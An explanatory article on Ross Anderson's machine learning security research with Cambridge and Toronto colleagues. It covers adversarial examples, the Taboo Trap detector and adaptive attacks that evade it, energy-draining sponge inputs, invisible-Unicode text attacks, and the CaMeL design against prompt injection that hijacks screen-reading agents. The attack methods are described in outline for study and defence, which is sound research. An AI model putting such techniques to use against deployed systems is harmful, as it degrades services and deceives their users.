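# Ross Anderson's machine learning security research with colleagues at Cambridge and Toronto

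## Who did the research and why they treated machine learning as a systems security problem

Ross Anderson was a British computer scientist and a professor of security engineering at Cambridge and Edinburgh. For most of his career he studied failures in real systems, including payment cards, medical records and prepayment electricity meters. From 2018 until his death in March 2024 he also worked on machine learning security with a group of mostly younger researchers at Cambridge and, from 2020, Toronto. Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao or Nicholas Boucher was first author on most of the papers, and Anderson was usually the senior author or supervisor.

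The group studied inputs that make a model run slowly, text containing invisible characters, training data that arrives in a harmful order, compilers that plant hidden behaviour, and weak random number generators. Few of these are faults in a model's predictions themselves. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Anderson defined security engineering as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error or mischance", and he meant complete systems. On that view, a machine learning model is one component of a system, and an attacker will target whichever component is weakest.

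### Basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input such as a photograph, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output such as a probability for each of "dog", "cat" and "car". The intermediate values between the layers are called activations. To train the network, a developer runs examples with known answers through it, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most developers do this on small batches of data in random order, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Using the trained network on new inputs is called inference.

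An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual way to find one is to run the logic of training backwards. Training holds the data fixed and moves the parameters to lower the loss; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and moves the input to raise it. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ that does the following:

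maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, L is the loss, and ε caps the size of the change so that a person will not notice it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that such changes exist for image classifiers and that gradient methods find them. In his September 2021 lecture *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, Anderson gave the example of a bird picture that a network mistakes for a car after a few tiny changes. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs on such inputs.

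The difficulty of the attack depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's knowledge, access and goals. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and so can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can't, and has to either learn from the model's outputs by querying it or build a substitute model and attack that. Attacks on a substitute often work on the original model too, so keeping the parameters secret gives only modest protection.

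Security engineers traditionally group their aims into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (outputs stay correct) and availability (the service stays usable). Making a model classify a bird as a car is an attack on integrity, and most robustness research has been about such attacks. Anderson also considered the other two aims. Confidentiality fails when a customer queries a commercial model often enough to copy it, which he thought worried companies more than the privacy of the people in their data. Availability fails when an input takes the model so long to process that other users get no service. He pointed out that classical computer security had also neglected availability until the 1990s.

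### The collaborators and their work, 2018 to 2026

The work began at Cambridge. Shumailov was Anderson's doctoral student, and Zhao was also doing a PhD there. Robert Mullins, a Cambridge computer scientist, had worked with Anderson on circuits for secure smartcards as early as 2002. That background in hardware probably helps explain why the group thought about energy use and compilers. Much of the money came from Bosch, which makes car parts, including machine vision systems, and wanted those systems to be robust. Shumailov held a scholarship from the company's research foundation.

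The first two preprints appeared in autumn 2018. Zhao led one on whether compressing a network to fit on a small device changes how easily an attacker can fool it. Shumailov led the other, on the Taboo Trap, a defence that trains a network to avoid certain internal values and raises an alarm when an input produces them. Over the next year and a half, the group developed the alarm further, and Zhao led a study of attacks on models that play games.

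Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto co-authored the June 2020 paper on sponge examples, which are inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov later became a postdoctoral fellow in Papernot's group. The group's page on him, CleverHans' *Ilia Shumailov*, lists their joint papers from 2020 to 2022. Murat Erdogdu, another Toronto researcher, joined them for the April 2021 paper on the data ordering attack, which harms training by changing only the order or grouping of genuine data. Anderson had taken up his Edinburgh chair in February 2021, working there one day a week while keeping his post at Cambridge.

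That year was the busiest. In June David Khachaturov led a paper on markpainting, a way to alter a photograph so that software for filling in missing parts of a picture leaves visible marks. The same month Boucher, another of Anderson's research students, led a paper on changing a text's underlying character codes without changing its appearance. He and Anderson applied the same technique to program source code in November. A 2022 paper, with Clifford as first author, showed how a compiler could insert a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. The main series of papers ended with two preprints in the early summer of 2023. Shumailov led one on model collapse, the degradation of models trained over generations on the output of earlier models, and Pranav Dahiya led the other, on attacks through random number generators. Both were formally published in 2024, after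 Anderson's death, the first in *Nature* and the second at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

Anderson's co-authors have stayed in the field. Shumailov held a junior research fellowship at Christ Church, Oxford, and was then a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He and Zhao, who runs a laboratory at Imperial College London, later worked together at the AI Sequrity Company, a start-up that sold protection for AI applications. A copy of Sequrity's website carries a notice that the firm is winding down, though Shumailov still describes himself on his own page as building a company to secure AI. Mullins remains at Cambridge. He and Anderson are the named advisors of *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), a doctoral thesis whose subjects include sounds that override a language model's safety training and a filter that removes malicious endings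 from prompts. Papernot, still at Toronto, started and supervised the project described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which built a working prototype of a worm driven by AI agents.

### Anderson's security engineering argument

Anderson thought the machine learning community had forgotten, or never learned, some recent history. Anti-virus software once searched files for known strings of code, so virus writers began writing viruses that changed their own code. In the early 2000s, spam filters began learning from the content of messages. Spammers responded by poisoning the training data, for instance by marking spam as "not spam" from accounts they controlled. By the end of that decade, Anderson recalled, a typical bank's fraud engine extracted perhaps fifty signals from the stream of transactions and tried every classifier in a standard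 software toolkit. People had therefore been using statistical learning against live opponents for years before deep neural networks took over image recognition in 2012.

Anderson also warned about problems with machine learning that didn't depend on an attacker. In the second edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2008), he wrote that anyone who built an intrusion detection system by data mining ran a serious risk of discriminating. If the system used neural networks, its owner would have "no way of explaining to a court" the rules behind its decisions. He added that opaque rules could also breach European data protection law. He was still using the passage on a slide in 2021, next to a remark that insurers had started to redline again, treating whole neighbourhoods as bad risks.

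Anderson drew the general lesson in blog posts under the *Security engineering* heading of Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. He wrote that the boom after 2012 had brought in hundreds of thousands of engineers, most of them without this background, and that many of their products were easy to break with tricks that had been around for years. His evidence was the list of attacks his own group had found, not a survey of products. He insisted that systems with neural network components "are still computer systems", open to the well-known attacks on computers as well as to new ones.

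Anderson's favourite example of machine learning as a systems security problem was randomness. Cryptographers had learned from repeated, painful experience that a system relying on random numbers needs numbers that are truly random, and needs to keep adversaries away from whatever generates them. Stochastic gradient descent also relies on randomness, in the order of its training data. Yet large training sets are often held by different departments or firms, and reach the data centre through outside delivery networks. Any of these parties could interfere with the order, and few developers had thought to protect it.

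Another old rule was to plan for the worst case. If the owner of a translation service buys only enough computing power for the average sentence, the service will run short when somebody sends sentences chosen to be slow. Anderson's remedy was either to build for the slowest possible input or to limit how much computation any input may use. "Real system engineers have known this stuff for decades", he complained, and the enthusiasts ignored it. Limiting computation is cheap, but some honest inputs that happen to be slow will go unanswered, so somebody still has to decide how the rest of the service handles them.

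Anderson usually wanted to put the defence at the level of the system. In the abstract of a talk he gave in June 2021, preserved in the University of Edinburgh's *ICSA Colloquium/SPT Seminar* (2024), he called for a shift from designing "secure" classifiers to designing secure systems that use classifiers as components. His reasoning was partly economic. Making a vision model robust damages its performance. A malicious person could cause a crash by projecting a misleading image on to a motorway bridge, but could as easily do so by stealing traffic cones from roadworks, which people don't worry about. If attacks are possible but rare, and do not scale, a car maker might do better to detect them and raise an alarm than to accept worse vision on every journey.

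The weak point in that reasoning is the phrase "do not scale". Anderson told audiences that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, and an image that fools every car of a given make could affect many more cars than a few missing cones would. The Taboo Trap was meant to address this by giving each copy of a model its own secret set of forbidden values, so that an attack on one copy would be less likely to work on the rest. The economic case therefore depends partly on how well those differences between copies hold up against a determined attacker.

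A more recent paper, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), describes a system-level defence for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its co-authors include Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Papernot. A web page can carry hidden instructions that hijack such an agent, so the design uses two models. A planner, which never sees the screen, writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for anticipated situations. A second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and an ordinary program uses the answers to choose a branch. A malicious page may still fool the second model, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

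The guarantee comes from the structure and would hold even if the second model were easy to fool. The structure also reduces performance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. It does not stop every attack either, since Foerster and colleagues found that a fake cookie banner could still steer the agent down a branch that was in the plan but served the attacker.

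### Situational awareness and manners for robots

A designer who prefers alarms to robust models still has to decide how the system should respond when an alarm goes off. Anderson and Shumailov discussed this problem in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short paper they put online in May 2021, using an incident in Berkeley as their example. A food-delivery robot with a smiling face on its screen kept bumping into Shumailov on the pavement, whatever he did, until he stepped off. There was no protocol he could use to signal to the robot that he felt threatened.

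Their case against full defence at all times starts from biology. Animals under threat benefit from tensing their muscles and raising their heart rate, but an animal that never relaxes gets ill. Anderson said in his lecture that people cannot all live in castles and drive armoured cars. They saw a similar trade-off in machine learning. Training a model on large numbers of adversarial examples helps against small changes to the input, but it lowers the model's performance and leaves it vulnerable to other kinds of adversarial examples. They concluded that the most practical defence will often be to detect the attack and fall back to a more conservative mode of operation. A fragile component is then useful because it can give warning of an attack, like the canary in a mine.

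A car's conservative mode might sound an alarm and bring the car safely to a stop. According to Anderson and Shumailov, some countries already required autonomous vehicles to have a safety kernel, a simple core that slows a confused vehicle to a stop in its lane. They admitted that this is harder than it looks, because vehicles often lose track of their lane at roadworks. They also admitted that an alarm for abnormal inputs needs a definition of normal ones, a problem that designers of intrusion detection systems had long struggled with.

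They used "manners" to mean the signals with which strangers show what they intend and settle small conflicts without knowing who the other party is. Security protocols normally begin by establishing identity. That doesn't work on a street in Naples or Delhi, where people step out and raise a hand to slow the traffic, because a robotaxi cannot authenticate every pedestrian, "let alone every elephant, dog or cow". It has to decide whether to stop or to creep forward with the horn blaring. Human drivers manage this with eye contact and small changes of speed, and Anderson thought the lack of any equivalent could make self-driving cars unworkable in towns.

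The researchers proposed that a delivery robot should be able to say sorry. They also suggested that the law might require drones to back away from a person who makes an agreed hand sign, much as geofencing already keeps them out of restricted airspace. Robots might carry visible numbers so that people could complain about them instead of resorting to force. Angry citizens had already tipped over delivery robots, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars and put sauce on the sensors of security robots. The researchers expected companies to make robots small and cute for commercial reasons, and they looked to recorded evidence, bad publicity and the courts to restrain the worst conduct.

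The paper offers arguments but no experiments, and one encounter on a pavement is little evidence of how often such things happen. The group tested the Taboo Trap and the sponge attacks, which the argument relies on, in separate papers. Those tests concern what a model does with its inputs, so they don't establish whether a car that becomes cautious at every alarm is safer overall than one that ignores rare attacks, or whether a hand sign would have helped Shumailov.

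Anderson and Shumailov themselves raised a serious objection. An opponent who knows that machines become cautious under attack can flood an area with adversarial examples just to keep them cautious, a tactic the pair called stress jamming. An image that makes one car slow down and stop could, if placed all over a city, bring traffic to a halt while every safety mechanism worked as designed. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, the attacker might not need a separate one for each make of car. Anderson and Shumailov proposed no defence and left the problem to future research.

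## Detecting attacks instead of making every model robust

Most research on adversarial examples aims to build models that keep giving the right answer under attack, so that no alarm is necessary. The standard method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model throughout its training and teaches it the correct answers. Anderson's group designed the Taboo Trap to detect attacks instead, and a large part of the reason was that it needs less computation than adversarial training.

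### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

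minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of permitted changes, typically all those that change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for an adversarial example. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch, the developer runs the attack and then adjusts the parameters using the images it produced.

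A network's robustness depends partly on the attack used to train it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back inside S after each one. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM changes overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks in their tests.

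On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. Training also took several times as much computation, because each update required a seven-step attack first. Small networks trained this way sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

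The trade-off has improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, with the same limit of 8 per pixel, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, the most robust model scored 78.8% on clean images and the best ordinary one 91%. Some of that difference comes from network design. Among models of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later methods may do better.

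Making a model robust has this drawback on every input, attacked or not, and protects only against changes inside S. Anderson therefore thought an alarm that detects attacks might have less of a drawback where attacks are rare.

### How the Taboo Trap works

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, designed their detector for cheap devices that run on batteries. The developer begins by profiling the network. This means running the training images through it and recording, for each image, the largest activation in each layer. From these maxima the developer picks a threshold for each layer, at some chosen percentile. The next step is to retrain the network with an extra term in the loss:

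total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for activations above their layer's threshold

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the largest activation in one layer is usually about 10. The developer might set the threshold at 8 and retrain the network until genuine photographs produce only activations below 8 in that layer and are still classified correctly. When the device is in use, it compares every activation with the threshold for its layer and raises the alarm if any is higher.

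The group hypothesised that an attacker who follows the gradient will often drive some neurons to unusually high values. Like a time limit against sponge examples, the alarm responds to abnormal behaviour and does not need to be trained on sample attacks.

The largest network tested was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Its false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was under 1%. The table gives its results under attack, with the size of the changes to pixels measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that will make the network assign it to a different class.

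| Attack on ResNet18 | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.02 | 60% | 1% |
| FGSM, size 0.04 | 35% | 16% |
| FGSM, size 0.08 | 8% | 91% |
| PGD, size 0.07 and above | 1% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 1 to 5 steps | 71% to 26% | 2% to 5% |

The alarm worked well against attacks that made large changes to an image, but it missed many of the subtler ones. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 out of 255 is about 0.03 on this scale, between the first two rows, where the alarm missed most successful FGSM attacks. It also did worse on smaller networks, catching 79% of successful PGD attacks on a compact CIFAR-10 classifier and about 64% on LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

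On ResNet18, the alarm also went off for many attacks that failed to fool the network, including 71% of failed five-step DeepFool attacks. A failed attack does no direct harm, but detecting it adds to the situational awareness that Anderson and Shumailov wanted machines to have.

The Taboo Trap's main advantage was that it needed little extra computation. Shumailov and colleagues compared it on LeNet5 with two earlier detectors, counting the multiply-and-add operations that make up most of a network's computation. The Taboo Trap added none, because it only compares numbers with thresholds. MagNet, which runs an additional detector network, added 20%, and SafetyNet, which replaces the last layers and attaches a second classifier, added over 2,000%. But MagNet caught 100% of DeepFool attacks and SafetyNet caught 82% to 92%, while the Taboo Trap caught only 14%. SafetyNet was helped by having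 trained on DeepFool examples.

### The choice of taboo as a key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Shumailov and colleagues wanted to apply a similar principle to neural networks. Their key is the developer's choice of which layers to watch and which values to forbid, and a developer can train different versions of a product with different keys. One of their LeNet5 variants kept first-layer activations between 0 and 1, while another permitted three separate ranges, 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5, in every layer. The first detected 92% of PGD attacks and the second 61%, so the choice of key affects how well the detector works as well as how predictable it is.

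Anderson and his colleagues suggested that a vendor could sell one version of a model to the public and another to industry, so that an attack developed on the first would not work on the second. If an attacker worked out the taboo, the vendor would change it.

The comparison with cryptography slightly overstates the Taboo Trap's strengths. Replacing a key means retraining the network and distributing a new copy. Cryptographers can also say how many keys an attacker would have to try, whereas the Taboo Trap experiments covered three variants and did not establish how many useful ones exist.

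### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already raised a serious objection to detectors of this kind. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they studied ten detectors and broke every one. They wrote a new loss function for each, so that the attacker would search for an image that both fooled the classifier and got past the detector.

An attacker who knew a Taboo Trap's thresholds could do much the same by maximising

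L(f(x + δ), y) − c × (total amount by which activations exceed their thresholds)

where c sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying quiet. The defender's training penalty practically supplies the second term. Shumailov and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their detection rates are therefore for attackers who take no account of the alarm.

*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* notes that detection seems easier than robust classification, yet adaptive attacks had broken most detection methods. A closer comparison is the alarm built at the University of Chicago by Shan, Wenger and colleagues and described in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020). They planted weaknesses in a network to attract the attacker's search, then watched for inputs whose activations resembled the ones those weaknesses produce. The alarm did well against standard attacks, but before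 publication they worked with an outside collaborator on attacks tailored to the design, and these weakened it. Shan and colleagues also point out that MagNet is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, so its perfect score against DeepFool overstates its robustness.

The Taboo Trap researchers replied that they had aimed only to detect attacks that need little computation and can be used at scale. They conceded that iterative methods could break the defence, but wrote that "detecting these expensive attacks is not the aim of our detection method". The trap is meant for an attacker who makes one large, crude change and hopes it works on many devices.

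That is a reasonable aim for a defence that needs almost no extra computation, but only if the keys stop a single attack that took a lot of effort to develop from working on every copy of a product.

### Sitatapatra and the certifiable version

In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) set out to test this. They imagined a firm that uses the same vision system in cameras for bank vaults and for homes. A robber can't experiment on the vault camera, but can buy the home model and use it to develop an attack.

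Sitatapatra adds two small modules, a detector and a guard, after each layer that scans the image for patterns. The detector puts each activation x through a secret formula and checks that the result stays under a limit, for instance 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6. The guard multiplies parts of the layer's output by constants generated from the key, so networks with different keys learn different parameters and give an attacker different gradients. Together the modules increased the number of arithmetic operations by between 0.6% and 7.5%.

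The researchers then built attacks on one keyed ResNet18 and tried them on another. The detector caught at least 95% of images from C&W, a slow and powerful attack that made large changes to the images in these tests. It caught under 8% of DeepFool images and at most about 1% of PGD images, although the PGD images cut the second network's accuracy from about 94% to 61%. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could detect above 95% of all adversarial samples on this network, but only their C&W results support that claim.

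The keys also have to differ enough. When the researchers changed 3x to 4x in the formula above, attacks still transferred in one direction. Each key needs its own training run, so they thought it impractical to give every cheap device its own key. They proposed a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for a mass-market product. Some makers of pay-TV smartcards had similarly divided their products into families.

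Unexpectedly, an attack often carried traces of the network it came from. A classifier identified which of four keys an FGSM attack had come from 72% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 40% on a mixture of attacks. A vendor could use this to find out which product line an attacker had bought and change that line's key.

The researchers acknowledged that an attacker with access to a device running Sitatapatra could watch its inputs and outputs and build working attacks against it. At best, Sitatapatra addresses the problem of scale, and the PGD results show that it does so only partly.

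The group next tried to guarantee detection. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) introduced the Certifiable Taboo Trap, which the group said could certifiably detect changes of certain sizes, under an assumption it considered reasonable. If the assumption is true, the guarantee should hold for changes of those sizes however cleverly the attacker searches.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe the guarantee more narrowly. They say it certifies that clean inputs will not set off the alarm, but the system can still miss attacks. This would be useful for a car that stops whenever the alarm sounds, because the car would rarely stop when there was no attack. The guarantee would not answer the objection about adaptive attackers.

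Zhang and colleagues show that a detector can catch every successful attack up to a given size by rejecting every image near the boundary between two classes, provided there is a known limit to how fast the network's output can change. Because of that limit, a small alteration can't move an image far past the boundary. For ordinary networks they have to estimate the limit, and the formal guarantee then covers only some attacks.

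On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the main tests, but they also raised false alarms on about 30% of clean images at a small attack size and 93% at a size five times larger. Adversarially training the network first cut one detector's false alarm rate at the larger size from 93.6% to 32.2%. Robust training and detection can thus work together, but an owner who combines them still has to do the robust training.

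### Other attacks and system-level defences

The group also did conventional robustness research, publishing perturbation attacks on game-playing agents and on networks that recognise objects from 3-D point clouds, the sets of measured points that a laser scanner produces. In the markpainting work with Khachaturov, they used the same technique as a defence. If someone tries to erase a watermark from a treated picture using software that fills in missing areas, the software may put the watermark back.

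Later work on AI agents moved the defence outside the model. The screen-reading agent of Foerster and colleagues is named after CaMeL, the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL treats the language model as a black box and does not try to make it resist such hidden instructions, usually called prompt injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan for using tools is a program in a restricted version of Python. The system labels data by its origin and checks each tool call against a policy as the program runs.

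This allows finer control than a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do on the machine. If a sandbox permits email at all, a hijacked agent can send private data out in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data came from and block that message. Python is a weak point, because some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing it with a simpler language built for security, with explicit conditions and limits on loops.

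## Attacks through the input: slow inputs and invisible characters

An input can do damage regardless of what the model answers. Sponge examples are inputs designed to be slow to process or to need a lot of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built them by exploiting the fact that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. Engineers design models and chips to be fast on average, using shortcuts that don't help with every input. The group compared this with Spectre, an attack that exploits the way ordinary processors predict what they will have to do next.

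### Why some inputs need more computation

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed dictionary. Familiar text fits into few tokens. The 16-character word "athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but it takes seven with one typing error, and a string of the same length written by an attacker can take 16. Shumailov and colleagues compared the extra work of processing more tokens to an email conversation with an academic from another field, in which you have to look up every technical term.

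A translation model then writes its output one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence. Each step depends on all the input tokens and on all the output so far. The group estimated how the cost of this loop grows:

cost ∝ input tokens × output tokens × input embedding size × output embedding size

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. An attacker who gets four times as many input tokens and ten times as many output tokens from the same number of typed characters makes the loop do about forty times as much computation.

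Attackers have much less freedom with image classifiers, since software usually crops or scales every picture to the same size first. They can still change how many zeros the network produces. Many networks apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which turns negative activations into zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A picture that produces fewer zeros makes these chips use more energy, but it has no such effect on chips that don't skip zeros.

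### The search and the three attackers

Shumailov and colleagues found most of their sponge examples with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. The attacker starts with a pool of random sentences or images, measures how much energy or time the model uses to process each one, keeps the top 10%, and combines them in pairs to make the next generation. For text, the attacker joins the left part of one sentence to the right part of another, then changes some words at random. For images, a white-box attacker can instead follow the gradient towards larger activations.

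The group considered three attackers. The white-box attacker can estimate the number of operations directly. The interactive black-box attacker sends as many queries as necessary and times the replies or measures the energy used. The blind attacker can't take these measurements and has to send inputs that worked on another model.

The table gives white-box results from the May 2021 version of the paper. Each figure is energy use on a graphics processor, relative to ordinary text of the same length.

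| Task | Input length | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is this sentence grammatical? | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| WSC: what does this pronoun refer to? | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| WMT14: English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| WMT18: English to German | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| WMT19: English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

Translation is vulnerable because the attacker can lengthen the output as well as the input. Longer outputs can't explain every increase in energy use, since it also rose almost 27-fold on the pronoun task, which has a short answer. On CoLA, random text worked nearly as well as text found by the search, so an attacker could skip the search.

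Blind attacks were much weaker. Sponge examples developed on one English–German translator raised its energy use 34- to 41-fold, depending on the hardware, but raised the energy use of three other translators only 1.8- to 2.8-fold.

Some accounts quote a much larger number from the paper's first version, dated June 2020, in which Shumailov and colleagues reported energy increases of up to 200-fold on language tasks. The 2021 revision supersedes those figures and changed some of them greatly. For CoLA inputs of length 30, the estimated increase on a simulated chip fell from about 40-fold to 1.3-fold, mostly because the estimate for ordinary sentences rose from 4.3 to 509 millijoules.

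### Microsoft's translator

The group also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, knowing nothing about how it worked. They sent about 200,000 queries of 50 characters each, although the service accepted up to 10,000 characters. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge example took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. All four runs of the search found inputs far slower than normal. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters, and the service gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

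The factor of 6,000 compares the worst input with the average one, and performance varied greatly within each pool. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure was storing earlier answers, so that a successful input was answered quickly when they sent it again and the search had to find new ones. They ran the tests one sentence at a time, at night, when the servers were easier to cool. They didn't try to deny service to anyone, so the experiment measured how long single requests took, not the effect of sending many at once. Microsoft later worked with them to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks kept by MITRE, a US research organisation.

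### Plain pictures as sponge examples

The 2021 version reported that energy use for image classifiers rose by only 1% to 3% on the simulated chip. On real graphics processors, the difference was too small to observe reliably.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that the attacker hardly needs a search. They noticed that the best sponge images had large areas of flat colour. The filters in a vision network respond to patterns, and where there is no pattern their outputs cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales these outputs and, more often than not, shifts them slightly upwards. This moves a tight cluster entirely above zero, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. A detailed image produces a wide spread of values, many of which stay negative and are set to zero by ReLU.

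Müller and Quiring therefore drew nearly uniform images at random. On ResNet-18, these images left 71% of the activations after ReLU non-zero, compared with 67% for the earlier gradient attack and 59% for ordinary photographs. On DenseNet-201, they did slightly worse than the earlier attacks. Müller and Quiring also tried picking the photographs that required the most computation from an existing collection, which gives the attacker inputs that look entirely harmless. These methods don't make the strongest attacks much stronger, but they let an attacker mount a weak one with almost no effort.

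### Limits on time and energy

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple way to limit computation. Before releasing a model, the owner measures the time or energy that natural inputs need and sets a cut-off above that. Any input that reaches the cut-off gets an error message. In posts on Light Blue Touchpaper, the group similarly suggested detecting attacks by monitoring how long the classifier takes to run. Limiting the number of requests per customer isn't enough, because a sponge example increases the time or energy each request takes.

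A cut-off is easiest to set where hostile text uses far more resources than normal text, as in translation, and harder where it uses only twice as many, as on CoLA. An owner would also have to set a time limit separately for each machine, because in some of the black-box experiments energy and latency varied by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations.

A phone can reasonably show an error message to save its battery. In a car's vision system, however, an answer that never arrives may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that engineers have to design such a system for the worst input and, if necessary, give it a conservative fallback mode.

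The same applies to current chatbots, which also write one token at a time. An attacker has more output to lengthen when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

### From slow text to invisible changes

Odd characters were a particularly easy way to slow down a translation system. Anderson (2021) noted on his lecture slides that inserting a few Chinese characters into Russian text would stall a translation. Anyone who looked at the text would see those characters, but Boucher, whom the sponge researchers thanked for his comments on their paper, wanted attacks that nobody would see. He explained in an interview for The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 11.20.21* (2021) that earlier adversarial examples for language systems had changed how the text looked.

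Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploited the difference between how text looks and how a computer stores it. Unicode, the standard for storing text, gives a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. A font turns the numbers into shapes on the screen. People read the shapes and language models read the numbers, so an attacker can change the numbers and leave the shapes alone. The group called such changes imperceptible perturbations and studied four kinds:

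- **Invisible characters** take up no space on the screen. Inside a word, they can make the tokeniser break it into pieces or treat part of it as unknown.
- **Lookalikes**, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". When the researchers replaced one letter of "paypal" with its Cyrillic twin, Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".
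- **Reordering** uses control characters intended for documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. They can make the screen show characters in a different order from the stored one.
- **Deletion** adds a character followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, but the model receives both.

In the most alarming example of reordering, a person sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored in reverse, so the French translation has account 4321 instead. Deletion is harder to use because most systems drop deleted text when somebody copies and pastes it, so the attacker has to send the stored text to the model directly.

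Pajola and Conti (2021) had published part of this idea two months earlier in *Fall of Giants*. They put zero-width characters into the negative words of hateful tweets and tested 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. In one test, Google Translate turned an English death threat into the Italian for "I love you". Boucher and colleagues described their attacks as the first imperceptible ones against modern language models, which is overstated for invisible characters, but they added the other three kinds and tested them on a wider range of tasks. Neither group invented the trick, since spammers and phishers were already using zero-width characters in 2018.

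### What a few changes can do

Boucher and colleagues also used an evolutionary search, and assumed an attacker who could see only the model's outputs. The attacker set a limit of up to five changes and searched for the places where they would do the most harm. For translation, harm meant the number of single-character edits needed to turn the original output into the new one. The attacker could also aim for a particular wrong answer or the longest running time.

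They tested translation, toxic comment detection, textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), name recognition and emotion recognition. The systems were five open models from Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. One change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three made most models practically useless.

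With five changes, the attacker could get a chosen answer from the entailment model up to 80% of the time, compared with about a third of the time with no changes. The attack worked about as often when the attacker could see only the model's final answer as when they could see its probabilities. In one example, a detector's rating of how likely an insult was to be toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the models for names and emotions, probably because the tokenisers discarded them or the training data already contained them. The tests on commercial systems were small, with 20 sentences for each translator and 50 for Perspective. However, examples made for Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's and vice versa, which suggests the weakness wasn't peculiar to one company.

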